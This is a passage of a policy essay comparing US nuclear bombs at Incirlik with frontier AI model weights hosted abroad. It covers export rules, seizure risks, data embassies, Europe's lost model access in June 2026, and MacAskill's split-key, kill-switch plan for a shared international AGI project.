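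Other evidence would help in judging the benefits of keeping the bombs at Incirlik. Heeley's argument is much weaker if American war plans assign the bombs targets that no submarine or bomber could cover equally well. Records of what Turkish ministers said to each other about the bombs would matter even more, because the main argument for keeping them is about how Turkey would feel if they were removed. None of this material is public, so people who agree about nearly everything that happened in 2016 can still disagree about the risk.

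### The Syria dispute of 2019

Relations worsened. Turkey bought S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia, and in 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, fearing that the Russian system would expose the aircraft's secrets. The F-35A would also have carried the newest American nuclear bomb for Turkey. In October 2019, Turkish troops invaded northern Syria.

That month the *New York Times* reported that officials had quietly reviewed plans for evacuating the bombs from Incirlik. One senior official said the weapons were now "essentially Erdogan's hostages". The official said that flying them out would in effect end the Turkish-American alliance, while leaving them would prolong a danger that the United States should have dealt with years before. Kristensen had heard of several such reviews since 2016, and of a lively argument inside the government.

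As a precaution, the United States had sent an extra security squadron from Aviano and, reportedly, military police from the Ohio National Guard. Satellite images from December 2017 and March 2019 show a C-17 transport plane at the entrance to the nuclear zone, with armoured vehicles around it. In one 2017 image, a truck appears to be towing a weapons trailer towards the plane, and in another, taken moments later, the truck has reached the tarmac. Kristensen could not tell whether the Air Force was moving weapons or practising.

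The vaults then in use in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had 96 empty spaces, so there was physically room for the bombs elsewhere in Europe. But each new host would have had to agree to take them, and public opposition made that unlikely, so Kristensen expected any evacuated bombs to go back to the United States.

The word "hostages" is slightly misleading, since Erdogan is not known to have made any threat about the bombs or asked for anything in return for their safety. Turkey gained leverage without trying to seize the bombs, because American officials had already decided that removing them would be too damaging.

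### New bombs for Incirlik, 2019 to 2026

Estimates of the number of bombs at Incirlik have fallen by about half since the coup attempt.

| Date of estimate | Bombs at Incirlik | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 90 | 40 of them for Turkish F-16s |
| 2016 to 2019 | About 50 | All for US aircraft |
| 2021 | About 20 | Apparently reduced, with no announcement |
| 2025 | 20 to 30 | All presumably of the new B61-12 type |

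The 2021 figure comes from *United States nuclear weapons, 2021* (2021), an edition of the survey in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which adds that a single C-17 could probably carry away the remaining bombs. The lower estimate does not prove a withdrawal, since the analysts may have obtained better information. But if the United States did remove about 30 bombs, it did so without ending the alliance, and the senior official in 2019 was perhaps too pessimistic, at least about a partial, unannounced withdrawal.

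The United States has replaced every older B61 bomb in Europe with the B61-12, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The B61-12 has a maximum yield of about 50 kilotons, compared with 170 for some of the older bombs. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) still lists Incirlik among the storage bases. Together, these findings mean that the United States has flown new bombs into Turkey since the coup attempt.

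Kristensen warned in 2019 that delivering replacement bombs would recommit the United States to the base. The replacement was also the best opportunity to leave. The Air Force had to remove the old bombs anyway, and could have cited a technical reason to delay the new ones until people stopped asking about them, but it apparently chose not to.

Turkey still insists that the base is its own. In March 2026 its armed forces said that every facility at Incirlik belonged to Turkey and that Turkish authorities had overall control of security, according to TRT World's *Incirlik Air Base remains under full Turkish control, military statement says*. They did not mention nuclear weapons. In public, relations at the base are cordial. That May, the American and Turkish ambassadors to NATO toured it together and met military leaders from both countries, according to DVIDS's *U.S. and Turkish Ambassadors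 to NATO visit Incirlik Air Base*.

Cumhuriyet's *NATO nükleer planını yeniliyor* (2026) reported that NATO agreed in June 2026 to modernise its nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning. Writing shortly before, walberque thought that new permanent storage sites were unlikely and expected two other changes. More allies buying F-35As could have them certified to carry American bombs without storing any at home. In a crisis, NATO could also spread its nuclear aircraft across many airfields, because Russia could now destroy all of the alliance's stationed bombs and their aircraft by striking seven bases.

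Certifying more aircraft would add pilots but no host states. Dispersing the bombs carries more risk of seizure, because it would put them on allied airfields that lack the vaults and perhaps the large guard force of a permanent site. It would also happen when the allies were most likely to disagree. Neither change restores Turkey's former role. President Trump wants to let Turkey buy the F-35 again, but American law forbids delivery while it keeps the Russian missiles, and i24NEWS found no evidence that Washington was offering a nuclear mission with the aircraft.

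### Why leaving costs more after a quarrel

The United States removed 40 bombs from Turkey around 2005 with little controversy. As late as December 2009, Jeffrey Lewis of Arms Control Wonk titled his account of a meeting with two senior officials of Turkey's ruling party "Official: Ankara Doesn't Need NATO Nukes". A government whose officials say this can probably accept a withdrawal without losing face. NATO reviewed its nuclear posture over the next three years and left the remaining bombs in place.

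By August 2016, withdrawing the bombs would have meant something different from an earlier withdrawal. Ozgur Unluhisarcikli, who ran the German Marshall Fund's office in Ankara, told DW that people might read too much into a withdrawal then and see it as a downgrading of the relationship. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, thought that if the United States said Turkey was too unstable for nuclear weapons, somebody would ask whether it was stable enough to be in NATO.

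Suppose, using invented numbers, that an owner who distrusts its host has a 50 per cent chance of removing its weapons in a given year, and that an owner who trusts its host has a 5 per cent chance of removing them for some routine reason. Observers who see a withdrawal would then have reason to think it more likely that the owner distrusts its host.

| Observers' belief, before any withdrawal, that the owner distrusts the host | Their belief after one |
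|---|---|
| 2% | 17% |
| 60% | 94% |
| 95% | 99% |

In good times most observers still think the withdrawal was routine. After a quarrel nearly everyone takes it as a verdict on the host. But the last row supports Kristensen's reply to the defenders of the deployment. He argued in 2019 that relations with Turkey were already in serious trouble and would probably get worse with or without the bombs. If everybody already believes that the owner distrusts the host, removing the weapons tells them very little. The political cost of leaving is greatest in between, when trust is in doubt and both governments are still trying to save it, which is roughly where the United States and Turkey were in 2016. (Beliefs are not everything, of course. A government may feel obliged to answer a public insult even when it contains no news.)

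Other allies also have reasons to keep the bombs in Turkey. Desmaele (2025) argues in *Still a useful myth?* that NATO has kept the bombs in Europe because they help to manage the alliance, even though supporters and critics largely agree that the present arrangement makes little military sense. The bombs draw attention away from how much each ally contributes to conventional defence, spread responsibility for NATO's reliance on nuclear deterrence, and oblige the United States to keep consulting Europeans. Withdrawing them from Turkey would put these benefits in question for governments that have no quarrel with Ankara. Proving that the bombs at Incirlik are militarily useless would therefore not be enough to get them removed.

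Kristensen doubted that the Pentagon would approve a proposal today to send nuclear weapons to Incirlik for the first time. The bombs stay mainly because they are already there, and because each crisis that makes them look less safe also makes removing them look more like a break with Turkey. An owner could avoid some of this by agreeing with the host, while they are on good terms, to move weapons in and out on a regular schedule. In the calculation above, if an owner who trusts its host removes its weapons in half of all years, observers learn nothing from a withdrawal about whether the owner still trusts the host.

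## Frontier models in data centres abroad, 2023 to 2026

Companies have been running AI models abroad for years, but nobody has published a count of them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule on the most advanced models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule did not restrict less advanced models, partly because their weights were "already stored at locations across the globe". The bureau also thought that American developers might need to keep even their best models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

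### Who holds the weights

The simplest way to use a foreign model is over the internet. The weights stay on servers in the owner's country, while the customer sends questions and receives answers. The customer's government can block the connection or demand records from local users, but it can't seize the weights because there is no copy in its territory. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had this kind of access to an American model in June 2026, and the owner was able to switch it off remotely.

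A company can also run the weights in a data centre abroad, either its own or a cloud company's. In 2023, for example, Microsoft began offering OpenAI's GPT-4 from its data centres in France. Microsoft decides who can log in to those servers, but French police can reach the building, and French law applies to the people who work there.

Some customers want the machines on their own premises. In 2025 Google began selling its Gemini models on servers that customers install in their own data centres, and it named Singapore government agencies among the first customers. The customer already has physical possession of the servers, so the model's owner has to rely on its contract and on protections built into the machines.

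Finally, a developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026 and promised the full file by 27 July. At two bytes per weight, the file would be 5.6 terabytes and fill the memory of 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so not everyone who downloads it could run it.

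| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the host government could take | Can the owner cut off the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | The owner, at home | Local users' accounts and records | Yes, at once |
| Copy run abroad by the owner or its cloud company | The company, in the host state | The building, the chips and possibly the weights | Yes, while the company still controls the servers |
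| Copy handed to a foreign operator or government | The operator, in the host state | The same, perhaps with the operator's help | Only if the contract or the hardware allows it |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing that it could not download | No |

Seizure is a danger only where a company or operator holds closed (unpublished) weights inside the host state. The United States briefly tried to regulate the holding of such weights abroad.

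### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published its rule five days before leaving office. It covered closed models whose training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text (the 6*ND* approximation), so a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold. The rule therefore covered only models that were larger or trained on much more text.

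Companies needed a licence to send such weights to any foreign country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would presume denial for most countries. It reasoned that one leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of all the model's capabilities, and that it would be hard to stop a leaked file from spreading further. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet. It also exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, since a would-be thief could download a better model for free.

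Eighteen partners got much easier terms. They included Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which all host American nuclear bombs, but Turkey was not among them. An American cloud company that met the security conditions could still have kept the weights without a licence in its own data centre in Turkey, or in nearly any other country not under an American arms embargo, because the exemption depended on where the company had its headquarters. Basing the exemption on headquarters is a sensible way to deal with untrustworthy customers, but it gives less protection against a host government, which can seize an American company's servers as easily as anyone else's.

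Companies never had to comply with the rule because in May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Many accounts say the administration rescinded the rule then, but according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the formal repeal came only with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed the export classification for model weights along with most of the old framework.

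### The rule of November 2026

The replacement rule covers chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which gives its aim as keeping foreign companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are in a foreign data centre that provides computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent.

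Under the rule, a foreign data centre's operator needs American permission to start renting computing power to a restricted customer, even if the chips arrived years before (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The United States is thus claiming a say over property on another state's territory long after the sale. The law firm WilmerHale doubts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that existing law allows all of this, because the bureau had lobbied for a bill to give it the power and Congress had not passed it.

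American export rules no longer have a category for model weights or a list of countries where companies may send them, so American companies mostly judge for themselves whether a given host country is safe enough. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June 2026.

### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025, the month it dropped the old rule, the Trump administration announced AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that the plans included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce, and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi agreement consisted of more than $80 billion in investments between companies.

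Even if each chip had only 80 gigabytes of memory, one year's delivery could run more than 40,000 copies of an 800-gigabyte model at once. A thief needs only one copy, but a host that took over the whole campus would also have the computing power to use the model on a huge scale, which few thieves have.

The two governments announced the Emirati agreement before they had settled how to secure the site. That July, Egan wrote that the security measures were still under development. The Commerce Department had said that American companies would operate the data centres. In November 2025 it let G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

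Egan supports the agreements but wants safeguards to keep China from using the chips and the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power. She would also keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies. These precautions are mostly against a partner that leaks technology or grows too strong. If the host turned against the owner, having American operators on the site would help only as long as the host let them work.

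### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services cloud facilities in the Middle East, in response to the American military operation Epic Fury. The attacks also interrupted the power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

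This account comes from *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, published in August 2026. Nothing in it suggests that anyone tried to take a model or that Bahrain's government did anything wrong.

The strikes still matter for relations between hosts and owners, because Bahrain was attacked partly for what Iran believed an American tenant was doing there. A host in that position has good reason to demand a say in what the servers do, or to want them removed. Opponents of American nuclear bombs in non-nuclear allied countries have long objected that the weapons make the host a target in the same way.

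### What Brookings worries about

The strikes are an example of the physical exposure that concerns Brookings. Cooling systems, transformers and generators are hard to hide, and losing any of them can stop a large cluster of chips. Stronger buildings, anti-drone jamming and air defences are available but expensive, and they may not hold up against repeated attacks by cheap drones. No agreement with the host can guarantee the buildings' safety.

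Theft is a second concern. Spies or disloyal employees might take model weights, training data or software, or secretly alter a system that other people rely on. They might also take the chips. An H100 is small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's processor, which is the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to carry off.

Brookings also worries about jurisdiction, because a host's laws may let it demand data or force a company to change how it operates. Even close allies have laws and intelligence services that do not always serve American interests. Its last worry is that if much of America's AI industry relied on sites abroad, the hosts could exploit that dependency during a quarrel, and moving the sites would be too expensive for the United States to threaten credibly. The United States might have to promise to defend the hosts, as some Americans already argue it must defend Taiwan because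 of its chip factories.

The argument about dependency resembles what happened at Incirlik, where leaving became harder as relations worsened. The obstacle there was mostly political, but leaving a five-gigawatt campus would also mean an enormous financial loss. An owner would therefore benefit from keeping enough spare capacity at home to make a threat to leave believable, but capacity on this scale is expensive, and a shortage of power at home is one reason to build abroad.

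This is a scoping paper for nine months of further research, so it identifies dangers without estimating how likely they are. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds data centres around the world, funds the project. The paper examines which kinds of work belong in which countries and does not oppose foreign sites in general. For example, training can be done almost anywhere, while answering users' questions benefits from being near them. The paper contains little about a host sending in troops, perhaps because a host that can use legal means would seldom need force.

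### Seizure by legal order

A host government that wants a model's weights can order the company that runs the data centre to hand them over. The order would go to the local subsidiary or to local employees with access to the servers. If they refused, the government could fine the company, withdraw its licence or arrest people. An employee who complied could copy the weights in minutes and might believe, perhaps correctly, that the law required it.

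Stable democracies use powers of this kind too. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked an old law on emergency supplies to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. It said it feared that Europe would lose important technology and production. China responded by stopping Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting chips that European carmakers needed, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. Neither side used soldiers, and the Dutch government gave way because the owner's side controlled supplies that the host needed.

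Legal orders can also be secret. In early 2025, according to press reports, the British government ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies from disclosing such orders. Rather than comply, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. Apple knew what the government wanted, but if a host state served a secret order on a local operator running someone else's model, the model's owner might never find out.

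The Pentagon's 1958 test for custody was that nobody could get at a weapon without "an act of force", which made a breach obvious. A secret order to copy a file involves no force and leaves the original in place. A model copy held abroad could therefore still pass the 1958 test after the host had taken the weights.

The obvious precaution is to let only people at the company's headquarters open the model file, so that an order to a technician in the host country achieves nothing by itself. But the government might then jail the technician until headquarters gave in, or order the subsidiary to keep the servers running while government experts tried to open the file. Their success would depend on the hardware.

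### Data embassies

A host can also promise not to use its legal powers. Estonia, which worries about losing its government records in a Russian attack, keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg. A treaty that the two countries signed in June 2017 bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the Estonian premises without permission and makes the equipment and data there immune from search and seizure. People call this a data embassy because it resembles diplomatic premises. The two governments wrote a separate treaty because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects ordinary embassies, does not clearly cover a server room with no diplomats in it.

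Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in April 2025. Its draft law would let foreign governments, and in some cases companies, keep data in Saudi data centres under another country's laws. That could make the kingdom more attractive to customers who do not trust its courts.

For an AI model, such a treaty would remove the easiest method of seizure. A local judge could no longer order an employee to copy the weights, and any official who tried to get them anyway would be breaking an international agreement. But the host would have to give up the power to investigate a large business on its own territory, which few governments would want to do. Estonia's databases are of little concern to the police in Luxembourg, but a model that serves millions of people might help some of them commit crimes.

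A treaty also cannot physically prevent a seizure. The Vienna Convention legally protected the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, when Iranian students stormed it and the new government took their side. The International Court of Justice ruled for the United States the following May, but Iran held its last 52 hostages until January 1981. A data embassy is best suited to a host like Luxembourg, which respects its treaties and wants to be known for doing so.

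### Europe's lost access in June 2026

The risks described so far fell on the model's owner, but in June 2026 its users had reason to worry. On 2 June Anthropic, an American AI company, opened Project Glasswing to Europe. The programme gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they can fix the flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, name ENISA and NATO among the organisations that gained access.

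Ten days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Mythos 5 and a more widely available model, Fable 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

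The government was apparently worried about a way to get past the models' safeguards. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think the stated reason was exaggerated. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Accounts differ on which model became available again on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say it was Mythos, while Woodward and Rogoyski report that international users regained the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards.

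The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and nobody has shown that it led to a successful attack on a European network. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say the danger is mostly in the future, because most intrusions still exploit basic mistakes such as unpatched software. But businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no right to compensation. The order had no published criteria and at first made no exception for allies. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

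Hosting Mythos on servers in Europe would not have kept it available, because the order was addressed to Anthropic, which would have had to disable a copy in Brussels just as it disabled those at home. To keep using Mythos that June, a European government would have needed its own copy of the weights, enough chips, people who could run the model without Anthropic's help, and the willingness to defy Washington.

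### Why users want their own copy

Woodward and Rogoyski compare Europe's position with its former dependence on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Because the United States could deny the signal in a crisis, Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Washington never cut Europe off from GPS, but it did briefly cut off Europe's access to an AI model that had already become part of somebody's defences.

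Several governments had already begun to look for alternatives. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions European Commission proposals to support home-grown AI and a group of companies, including BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. RUSI expects the American restrictions to push more countries towards such alternatives.

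Few smaller states can train a leading model alone. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and say that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for building and running them. They think smaller states can realistically aim to control inference by running models on their own machines and under their own rules.

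Published weights are the easiest to use for this, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But China could stop its companies from publishing the next generation, and in mid-2026 the best published models were still behind the best closed ones. In a British and American government test that July, the published model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the strongest closed models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. Even so, a country that relied on published weights to check its own software would probably have missed serious flaws that a better-equipped attacker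 could find.

The remaining option is to keep closed weights in the user's own country. A government could ask an American company for a copy that it can run by itself, and for a promise of regular updates to keep it current. The risk for the company is that if the host can keep running the copy despite an order from Washington, it can also keep the copy after a quarrel. Encryption with the key held in America would protect the company but would leave the host in the position Europe was in on 12 June.

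Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey would rather not depend on an American owner at all. They add that access to a finished model gives a country no say in how the developer trained it or how safely it behaves. They propose that mid-sized countries pool their money, chips and researchers to build frontier models together, though the partners would then have to decide who among them could switch the model off.

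## Proposals to divide control of a shared model among states, 2025 to 2026

States that own a model together must settle who can run it and who can switch it off. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed recent plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and more cheaply.

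MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the series that includes the plan, says the organisation does not plan to continue this line of research. In a note to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The plan is still worth studying because it is unusually concrete, with exact ownership shares and a draft treaty in plain English.

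### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill took the idea from Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. His nine proposed founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The five English-speaking countries already share secret intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. He leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later.

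Members would stop training the most advanced models on their own, and the project would hire one or more AI companies to train such models for them. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that respect the limits on training, whether or not they join. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be allocated by ownership share, except that companies and individuals would get none.

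Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Both protections have the same purpose. MacAskill wants to guard against the United States defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI. NATO's locks work in the opposite direction. The United States has the code to a bomb in Belgium, and the lock restrains the host. In MacAskill's plan the leading state is also the largest host, and its allies have most of the keys. (He does not discuss nuclear sharing, so this comparison is not his.)

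MacAskill thinks Washington might sign, because it would run the project from day to day while its allies shared the cost and guaranteed its supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold the machines that make those chips. But he admits that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which made an American company cut off its foreign users, gives more reason for that doubt. Other governments might hesitate too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state, which makes it an unusual thing for a state to want.

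### Splitting a key

For the encryption, MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a threshold scheme that splits a secret number among *n* parties so that any *k* of them can rebuild it and fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

Suppose that any two of three states, A, B and C, should be able to recover the number 7. Someone they all trust picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws a straight line with that slope that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at height 7. The line's heights are 10, 13 and 16 at one, two and three steps to the right of the axis. Each state gets the remainder after dividing one of these heights by 11, so A gets 10, B gets 2 and C gets 5.

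If A and B combine their points, they see that the height changes from 10 to 2 in one step. On this clock that is a rise of 3, because 10 + 3 = 13, which counts as 2. Subtracting 3 from A's 10 gives the height one step back, 7, which is the secret. A and C, or B and C, would reach the same answer. But A alone has only one point, and a line through it can cross the axis at any height from 0 to 10. The slope was chosen at random, so all eleven heights are equally likely and A's point alone gives no information about the secret.

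To require six parties, the trusted person uses a curve with five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the secret, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number. Each of the nine founders gets the height of the curve at a different point. Six points determine the curve, including its height at zero, which is *s*, but five points fit every possible secret equally well.

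In practice the founders would split the encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long, and leave the encrypted file whole. Each share in Shamir's method is about as long as the secret, so splitting an 800-gigabyte model directly would give every founder another 800 gigabytes to store. Cutting the file into nine pieces would be worse, because the project would need all nine to run the model and each founder could read its own piece.

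### What six of nine protects

Decrypting the stored weights would take two-thirds of the nine founders, or six states, so no state could do it alone and any four could block it by refusing to take part. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States, so its allies could open the model without it. The model would remain usable if up to three founders lost their key shares, for example through a fire or a coup.

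Splitting the key among the founders is a good answer to the worry that a joint project would let the technology spread. Intelsat shared all its technical information with its members, and a reader who commented on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, an earlier Forethought report, thought that a multilateral project would find such spread hard, if not impossible, to prevent. A reply suggested handing out encrypted chunks of the weights instead of sharing them with everyone. A spy or mutineer who stole one founder's share of the key would need five more to use it.

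The split key protects only stored weights, however. The company that trains the model has to work with unencrypted weights, and it would probably be American or American-owned, since MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An American legal order could therefore require its staff to hand over the weights before they were encrypted. Once six founders have decrypted the model for use, a government that seized the machines running it would not need the key shares. Whether it could extract the weights would depend on how well the hardware protects them.

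The founders also cannot cancel an old share, whereas the United States can change the code on a bomb. If a member leaves, the others can encrypt the next version of the model with a new key, but six old shares will still open any old encrypted copy that somebody has kept.

A party that creates the key alone also sees all of it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a way to avoid this on a small statistical problem. Several sites generate a key together, each keeps only its own part, and every site must help decrypt a result. Under this scheme each of the nine founders would have a veto, so a six-of-nine rule would need a different scheme that lets any six decrypt.

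A stricter system would require the founders' consent for each use of the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this shared model governance, in which training or inference requires all parties to agree. It lists methods that would let parties compute with weights that none of them can read. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) ruled out using the two main cryptographic methods to train large networks because they added far too much computation.

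### When the vote and the key disagree

The project would take most decisions by a simple majority of votes, so the United States could settle them alone with its 52 per cent. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other members together would have at most 48 per cent of the votes, so the United States would have a legal veto over every decision. It would have no cryptographic veto, because its share of the key would count for no more than New Zealand's.

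| Founders who agree | Can they decrypt the stored weights? | Can they take a major decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | No | No |
| The United States and four others | No | No, because only five founders agree |
| The United States and five others | Yes | Yes, with about 5 per cent of the votes from other members |
| All eight others, without the United States | Yes | No |

(The third row assumes that the eight split their 15 per cent equally and that all the equity carries votes.)

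The draft treaty has a looser rule, requiring two-thirds of the votes but not the separate agreement of the founders. This could matter a great deal at the start, before anyone has bought the remaining 23 per cent of the equity. If unsold equity is not counted, the United States would hold 68 per cent of the votes, or 78 per cent if the equity reserved for well-behaved countries also carries no vote. Both shares exceed two-thirds, so the United States could take major decisions alone. MacAskill evidently does not intend this, since he wants "meaningful constraints on US power" in the most important decisions. A real treaty would have to restore the requirement for the founders' agreement.

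Suppose six allies want to run the model and the United States objects. Running it would break the agreement, because the six could not win even an ordinary vote. But they would have enough shares to decrypt the file, and perhaps nearly half of the project's chips to run it on. The United States could use its own access to the kill switches or put pressure on allies whose defence it guarantees, but neither would get the decrypted weights back.

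The opposite conflict could also arise. The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not mention decryption, so the United States could argue that opening the weights is an ordinary matter and win the vote by itself. If four founders then withheld their shares of the decryption key, it would be legally entitled to open the file but unable to do so. The US government would be most tempted to seize a running copy if this happened in an emergency, such as a cyberattack that the model could help to stop.

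In both cases, whoever holds the key controls the model at first, because the key works without anyone's permission. Similarly, the crews of the allied aircraft on alert in 1960 could have used nuclear weapons that they had no authority to use.

The founders could split the key to match the voting rule. They could choose two random-looking numbers that add up to the key, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the eight allies so that any five could rebuild that number. The United States and five allies could then open the weights together, but neither side could do so alone. This arrangement would still protect the allies if the United States tried to break away with a stored copy. But Washington could also lock them out by withholding its number, which would leave them about as dependent as Europe was in June 2026. Allies who want a model that works whatever Washington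 decides should prefer a six-of-nine split, and the United States is less likely to accept one for the same reason.

Intelsat had a rule for breaking deadlocks. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent. For some, including budgets and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 per cent between them, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them permanently.

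MacAskill's plan has no equivalent, and the number of shares needed to use a split key cannot fall over time. Five shares would still be too few after 60 days. Intelsat's members took most of their decisions unanimously, so the exact thresholds may hardly matter while relations are good. Their record is a poor guide to a serious dispute over a shared model, because soldiers could seize a building that holds a copy but could not have seized a satellite in orbit.

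The American share of Intelsat's votes also fell over time, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped it at 40 per cent. MacAskill's treaty is also interim, and members would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States would keep its veto over major decisions but lose control of ordinary ones. The shares of an existing key would stay the same when the votes changed.

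### One leader or several?

The kill switches are meant to deal with a seizure of running machines, which the split key cannot prevent. But MacAskill does not say whether one leader can use them alone.

If any one leader can shut the project down, an ally can respond to an American takeover within minutes, without the others' agreement. But a mistake or a coup in any of nine countries could then stop a project that might by that point have cost trillions of dollars, and a government could threaten a shutdown to get a larger share of the profits. If the leaders have to act together, a single reckless government can do little harm, but a defecting United States could prevent a shutdown by frightening or persuading a few of the others into waiting.

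Some invented numbers show how large the difference is. Suppose the nine leaders choose independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of trying to shut the project down without good reason. If the United States really did defect, each of the other eight would have a 70 per cent chance of being willing and able to act.

| Leaders needed to shut down the project | Chance of a needless shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown if the United States defects |
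|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 99% |
| 6 | About 1 in 200 million | 55% |

In this example, requiring three leaders removes nearly all of the needless shutdowns while barely reducing protection. Real leaders would not act independently, because a false intelligence report could mislead several at once and the United States would put pressure on all of them together. A rule of three would therefore work less well than the middle row shows, though it would probably still be safer than either extreme. Stopping the model would take fewer founders than starting it, which is sensible if a wrongful shutdown does less harm than a wrongful use.

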